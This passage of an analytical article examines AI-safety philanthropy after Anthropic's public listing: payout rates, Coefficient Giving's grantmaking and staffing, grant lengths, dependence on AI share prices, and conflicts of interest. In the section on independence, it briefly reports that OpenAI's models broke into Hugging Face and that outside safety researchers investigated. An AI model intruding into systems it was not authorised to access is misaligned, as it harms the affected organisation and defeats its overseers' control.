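She used a valuation of $900 billion for Anthropic, but the company listed at $1.5 trillion. The Straits Times reports that about 20 per cent of Anthropic's shares will serve public purposes, counting the founders, the employees' matching programme and the new fund. At the offer price, those shares are worth $300 billion, twice what she had expected from the founders and employees.

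The spending rate is much less certain. In a July discussion published in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich said even wealthy people have tended to give only 1 to 1.5 per cent a year. At that rate, $370 billion would produce about $4 to $6 billion a year. Ransohoff had pointed out that foundations pay out 5 to 9 per cent a year on average and donor-advised funds 20 to 25 per cent. Fortune (2026) gives a similar figure for donor-advised funds, which together hold more than $300 billion.

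Reich objected to this kind of evidence because the industry publishes only totals. Some donors empty their accounts within a few years, others leave the money in them for life, and the law sets no minimum payout. But his own rate seems to be a percentage of rich people's total wealth, so it is probably too low for shares that the owners have already promised to charity. Berger, who was debating him, thought 10 per cent was a reasonable guess but the range of possible outcomes was very wide.

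Reich also said the money might come faster because some people at AI companies expect AI to end material scarcity within ten or twenty years, and so have little reason to save their charitable money for afterwards.

Timing matters as much as the total. OpenAI may not go public until 2027, most Anthropic employees have to wait until spring, and nobody outside Anthropic knows when its fund will make a grant. An AI policy group that bases its 2027 budget on $37 billion a year could easily run out of money before any of it arrives.

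### Spending before the new donors arrive

Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for its hurry. The first is that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they used to, perhaps within a few years. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking agrees, but adds that most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI were a long way off.

The second reason is that organisations need time to hire people and make plans before they can use a large gift. If new donors arrive in 2028, a group that expanded in 2026 will already have experienced managers. This would be a good reason to spend early even if transformative AI were thirty years away.

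Jeff Kaufman, who directs a pathogen-detection project at the nonprofit SecureBio, had made a similar case to ordinary donors in December 2025. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes the discussion his argument started among people who expected to benefit.

Suppose that other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and that a donor has $200,000. If she gives it all now, the charity has $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year. If she gives half now and half next year, it has $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. The second $100,000 adds 9 per cent to this year's budget but only 1 per cent to next year's. If each doubling of a year's budget does the same amount of good, that $100,000 does nearly nine times as much good this year as next.

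Kaufman acknowledged that Anthropic might fail or go public late, and that its employees might want to fund other things. Even if the $10 million never comes and other people give $1 million again next year, a small donor who gave everything now would have done only slightly better by splitting her gift. On the same assumption about doubling, giving everything now is the better bet if the $10 million has more than about a 10 per cent chance of arriving.

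Coefficient Giving can't rely on that calculation, because it supplies so much of the field's budget. If it spent most of its capital expecting new donors who never came, the field's income would collapse and grantees would have to lay off people they had just trained. Something like this happened to groups that had expanded relying on FTX's money.

One reader of Kaufman's post objected for a different reason. If the largest funders expected the new money, they would already have brought their own spending forward, until a dollar did about as much good in one year as in the next. Coefficient Giving seems to have done much of this in 2026. A small gift is therefore a smaller share of the field's budget than when Kaufman wrote, and the advantage of giving early is smaller.

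The argument is also weaker for groups that the new donors are unlikely to support. PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, can't expect much from people who build it. Its supporters have no reason to expect next year's budget to be ten times this year's, so they might as well spread their gifts evenly over time. The same applies to lobbying, because charities and Anthropic's fund face legal limits on it. A donor who is free to fund lobbying may do the most good by funding it and leaving the research to others.

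### The shortage of grantmakers

Coefficient Giving has simplified its approval process to spend faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Tsimerman is founding an institute to interest mathematicians in AI safety. Coefficient Giving also made its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

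Coefficient Giving says staff time is still the main limit on its work. When it advertised for AI grantmakers in spring 2026, it expected each new hire to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. It said that if it hired one fewer person, the money that person would have directed would usually sit in an account for another year. It often hired fewer people in a round than it had planned, and it had closed an open call for proposals because it lacked the staff to run it alongside other work.

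Some readers doubted that the shortage was real. One, who sometimes chooses grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five established AI safety groups that he thought could each use another $10 million. The fund hires people for a month or two to look at applicants and then gives away millions of dollars. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if that approach works, and whether the fund should stop if it doesn't.

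Coefficient Giving's staff answered that a good group can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want money from other donors to avoid depending on one, its next project may fall below the standard for a grant, or its application may be in a queue. They also said that new staff would spend most of their time deciding what the field lacked and persuading someone to start it, which takes far longer than judging an application.

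The answer is plausible for new organisations but less convincing for the queue of applications. If a sound application waits because nobody is free to read it, a temporary grantmaker could help. However, giving more to established groups doesn't immediately increase the number of people who can do the work. Coefficient Giving encourages some of its grantees to raise salaries to compete for talent, and they will spend part of that money hiring people away from one another.

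Readers and staff also disagreed about who could do the job. After an earlier appeal for applicants, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker had told one reader that the job needed fairly senior people, with perhaps six or more years' experience. The reader complained that, if so, the new appeal and the job advertisement should say this, because otherwise many bright people would waste time applying. Another staff member replied that his team had hired people straight from university for general roles, but could take only a limited number before it needed more managers. A second reader pointed out that the successful graduates he named had all been to Harvard or Oxford.

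If one person can give away $30 million to $100 million a year, giving away $1 billion a year takes 10 to 33 people. If a tenth of Ransohoff's $37 billion went to AI safety, it would take 37 to about 120. Reich thinks new donors should give much of their money to existing grantmakers, because donors can usually achieve only two of their three goals: being effective, giving everything away in their lifetimes and avoiding a large staff. Donors would then not have to recruit their own staff, but Coefficient Giving would make even more of the field's decisions.

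### Who pays for longer work

A grant's length is some evidence of how far ahead the funder is planning. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, got $68 million over three years. Redwood Research, which works on keeping control of AI systems that might not be trustworthy, got more than $70 million over two years. Both grants end before 2030. In 2019 the same funder gave the Georgetown centre a five-year grant.

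Coefficient Giving has also set up a team under Claire Zabel to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. Its other AI teams are organized by subject and try to allow for a range of arrival dates. Coefficient Giving mentions slow, neglected work among its priorities, but the grants it is proudest of are for groups that can grow fast.

A short grant can be part of longer support. Redwood's new money came within a year of an earlier grant of about $36.6 million, and Epoch AI's is a renewal. Two or three years may also be a sensible interval for reviewing work in a field that changes this quickly. But short grants limit what grantees can promise other people. A university with a three-year grant can't guarantee a student funding for a five-year doctorate unless it finds money for the last two years elsewhere or trusts the funder to renew.

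Epoch AI's new grant is worth nearly $23 million a year. Coefficient Giving had previously given it less than $34 million over four years, an average of less than $8.5 million a year. When the new grant ends, Epoch AI will have to shrink unless somebody keeps paying at the higher rate.

Few of the new donors seem keen to fund work lasting more than five years. Reich has found that rich people in Silicon Valley dislike permanent institutions and dread leaving behind a foundation with a thousand employees. He thinks this is admirable, but he also pointed out that Carnegie and Rockefeller built libraries and universities that still exist. He said universities could absorb gifts of $100 million or even $1 billion fairly quickly. Clara Collier, who edits Asterisk, objected that student numbers are falling and that small experimental colleges are struggling. Her objection applies more to founding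 a university than to paying for doctoral places at an existing one.

Reich also criticised funders who give a grantee a year to produce measurable results and refuse a second grant if there are none. He thought philanthropy is useful in a democracy because it can make long-term bets, while companies and politicians usually can't wait for results. But he also called evidence-based plans for the next 300 years mostly guesswork. A fifteen-year programme is well clear of both extremes.

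The OpenAI Foundation may eventually become the main exception. Berger suspects that it will become a private foundation, which would have to pay out about 5 per cent of its assets a year and could last indefinitely. On a $220 billion stake, the payout would be about $11 billion a year. The foundation would probably have to sell OpenAI shares to raise that much cash, and its health programme will compete with AI policy for the money.

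For now, a foundation with one project to fund could pay for what the large grants leave out. If Coefficient Giving covers the first three years of a doctoral programme, another funder could guarantee funding for the remaining years, so that the university can make firm offers to students and permanent staff. If Coefficient Giving renews its grant, the second funder might never have to pay anything.

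### Budgets that follow AI share prices

Most of the new money consists of shares in AI companies or depends on their price. Between 6 October and 20 November 2026, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI, lost 47.5 per cent of its value, and the Nasdaq index lost 17.9 per cent (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). Investors doubted that spending on AI would pay off soon enough. The slide continued on 25 November (Deutscher, 2026, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*).

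Anthropic's first two days on the market show how quickly a pledge can change in value. Its shares opened at $111.50, which made the founders' pledge worth about $150 billion. *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reports a price of $87.28 the next day, when the pledge was worth about $118 billion. The difference is more than thirty times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

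TNW argues that this makes outside scrutiny of AI companies depend on the companies' own share prices. If the shares fall, the budget for that scrutiny falls too, perhaps just when the companies are tempted to cut corners. Having many donors gives less protection than it seems to, because donors who work at Anthropic would all lose wealth at the same time.

The link between funding and share prices has some advantages. Share prices would probably rise most if AI were advancing very fast, which is when urgent safety work most needs money. If the shares crash because progress has slowed, the danger may be further away and a smaller budget may be enough.

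This reasoning works for urgent projects but not for slow ones. A fifteen-year programme is most valuable if transformative AI takes a long time to arrive. A crash would make a late arrival somewhat more likely, because AI companies would have less to invest, but it would also take away the programme's money. Anyone who wants to fund slow work from an AI fortune should therefore sell the shares for that part of the budget early and keep the proceeds in low-risk assets. The Olin Foundation's trustees likewise moved everything into bonds before making their final grants.

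Donors who expect AI shares to multiply many times over would give up most of that gain by selling early, and could end up with a much smaller programme than if they had waited. This matters less for grants they have already promised, because a third-year doctoral student who needs funding now wouldn't benefit from her funder being richer in 2035.

Gifts from Anthropic's donors don't carry the same legal risk as FTX's did. Kaufman told Transformer that even if the company's value collapsed, nobody would claw back gifts of shares that employees had honestly earned. Grantees could lose future income, but they would probably keep what they had already received.

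### Independence from the companies

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI invited Redwood Research and METR to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two METR researchers. Coefficient Giving funded Redwood, so Redwood could criticise OpenAI without risking its main grant. Berger told Semafor that this kind of expertise would not exist without philanthropy, since governments move more slowly and their AI institutes have had trouble keeping staff. He also expects regulators to hire some of these experts later, so the same grants may help staff future agencies.

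This independence would be harder to maintain if the money came from the company under review. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who now works there and led the drafting of the policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. An employee's donation might well comply with the policy, because it doesn't give the reviewer a financial stake in Anthropic, but a damaging report could still reduce the wealth of the reviewer's donors.

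Coefficient Giving faces a milder version of the problem. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson said they had moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, but they may still hope that the shares rise so that they can give more away. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Her accusation is hard to test, since a funder might turn down a protest group for many other reasons. Berger says that Coefficient Giving is not "the Anthropic Foundation".

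Coefficient Giving even funds some of the public discussion of these conflicts. It is the main funder of Transformer and also supports Asterisk, and both publications disclose this. Neither has avoided the subject, and Transformer printed Elmore's accusation. But readers judging whether the field is independent would have more confidence in a publication funded by neither Coefficient Giving nor an AI company.

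Some people in AI safety want donors to sell all their shares in AI companies, as some climate donors do with oil companies. Others reply that the gains could pay for a lot of safety work. A practical compromise would be for donors with shares in a company to let someone else choose who reviews it. This is easy to arrange for a few large donors but harder for thousands of employees.

### What a crash would do to the politics

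A deep and lasting crash could also damage the reputation of people who warned about AI. Some of them fear that the public would see them as alarmists who had believed the industry's advertising, and that new laws would be much harder to pass for several years. Losing funding and public sympathy at once would make it hard to keep staff. Falling share prices would not prove the warnings wrong, because a dangerous technology can still disappoint investors.

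Others in the field expect the opposite, that a crash would make regulation easier because AI companies would have less money for lobbying and less influence over politicians. Artists, environmental groups, whistleblowers and workers already have complaints about AI, and together they might support limits on computing power, stricter product liability and better protection for employees. Even those who hope for this concede that the public would become sceptical about artificial general intelligence, so rules aimed at it would be harder to pass.

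A crash would probably help bills about harms that people can already see, but would hurt bills about what a much more powerful system might do. Congress passed a major banking reform law less than two years after the crash of September 2008, but by then the crisis had cost millions of people their jobs. A crash that hurt mainly investors would cause less anger.

The slide of autumn 2026 is only a weak test, because it was recent and companies were still spending heavily on AI. It began about four weeks before the midterms, and Democrats still won on hostility to data centres. It also did not quiet the people most worried about AI. Hindustan Times reported that on the day Anthropic listed, protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on AI that improves itself.

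The foundation could protect its campaign against a crash by citing past events, such as the attack on Hugging Face. A senator who supports a bill because of those events can still support it after the crash.
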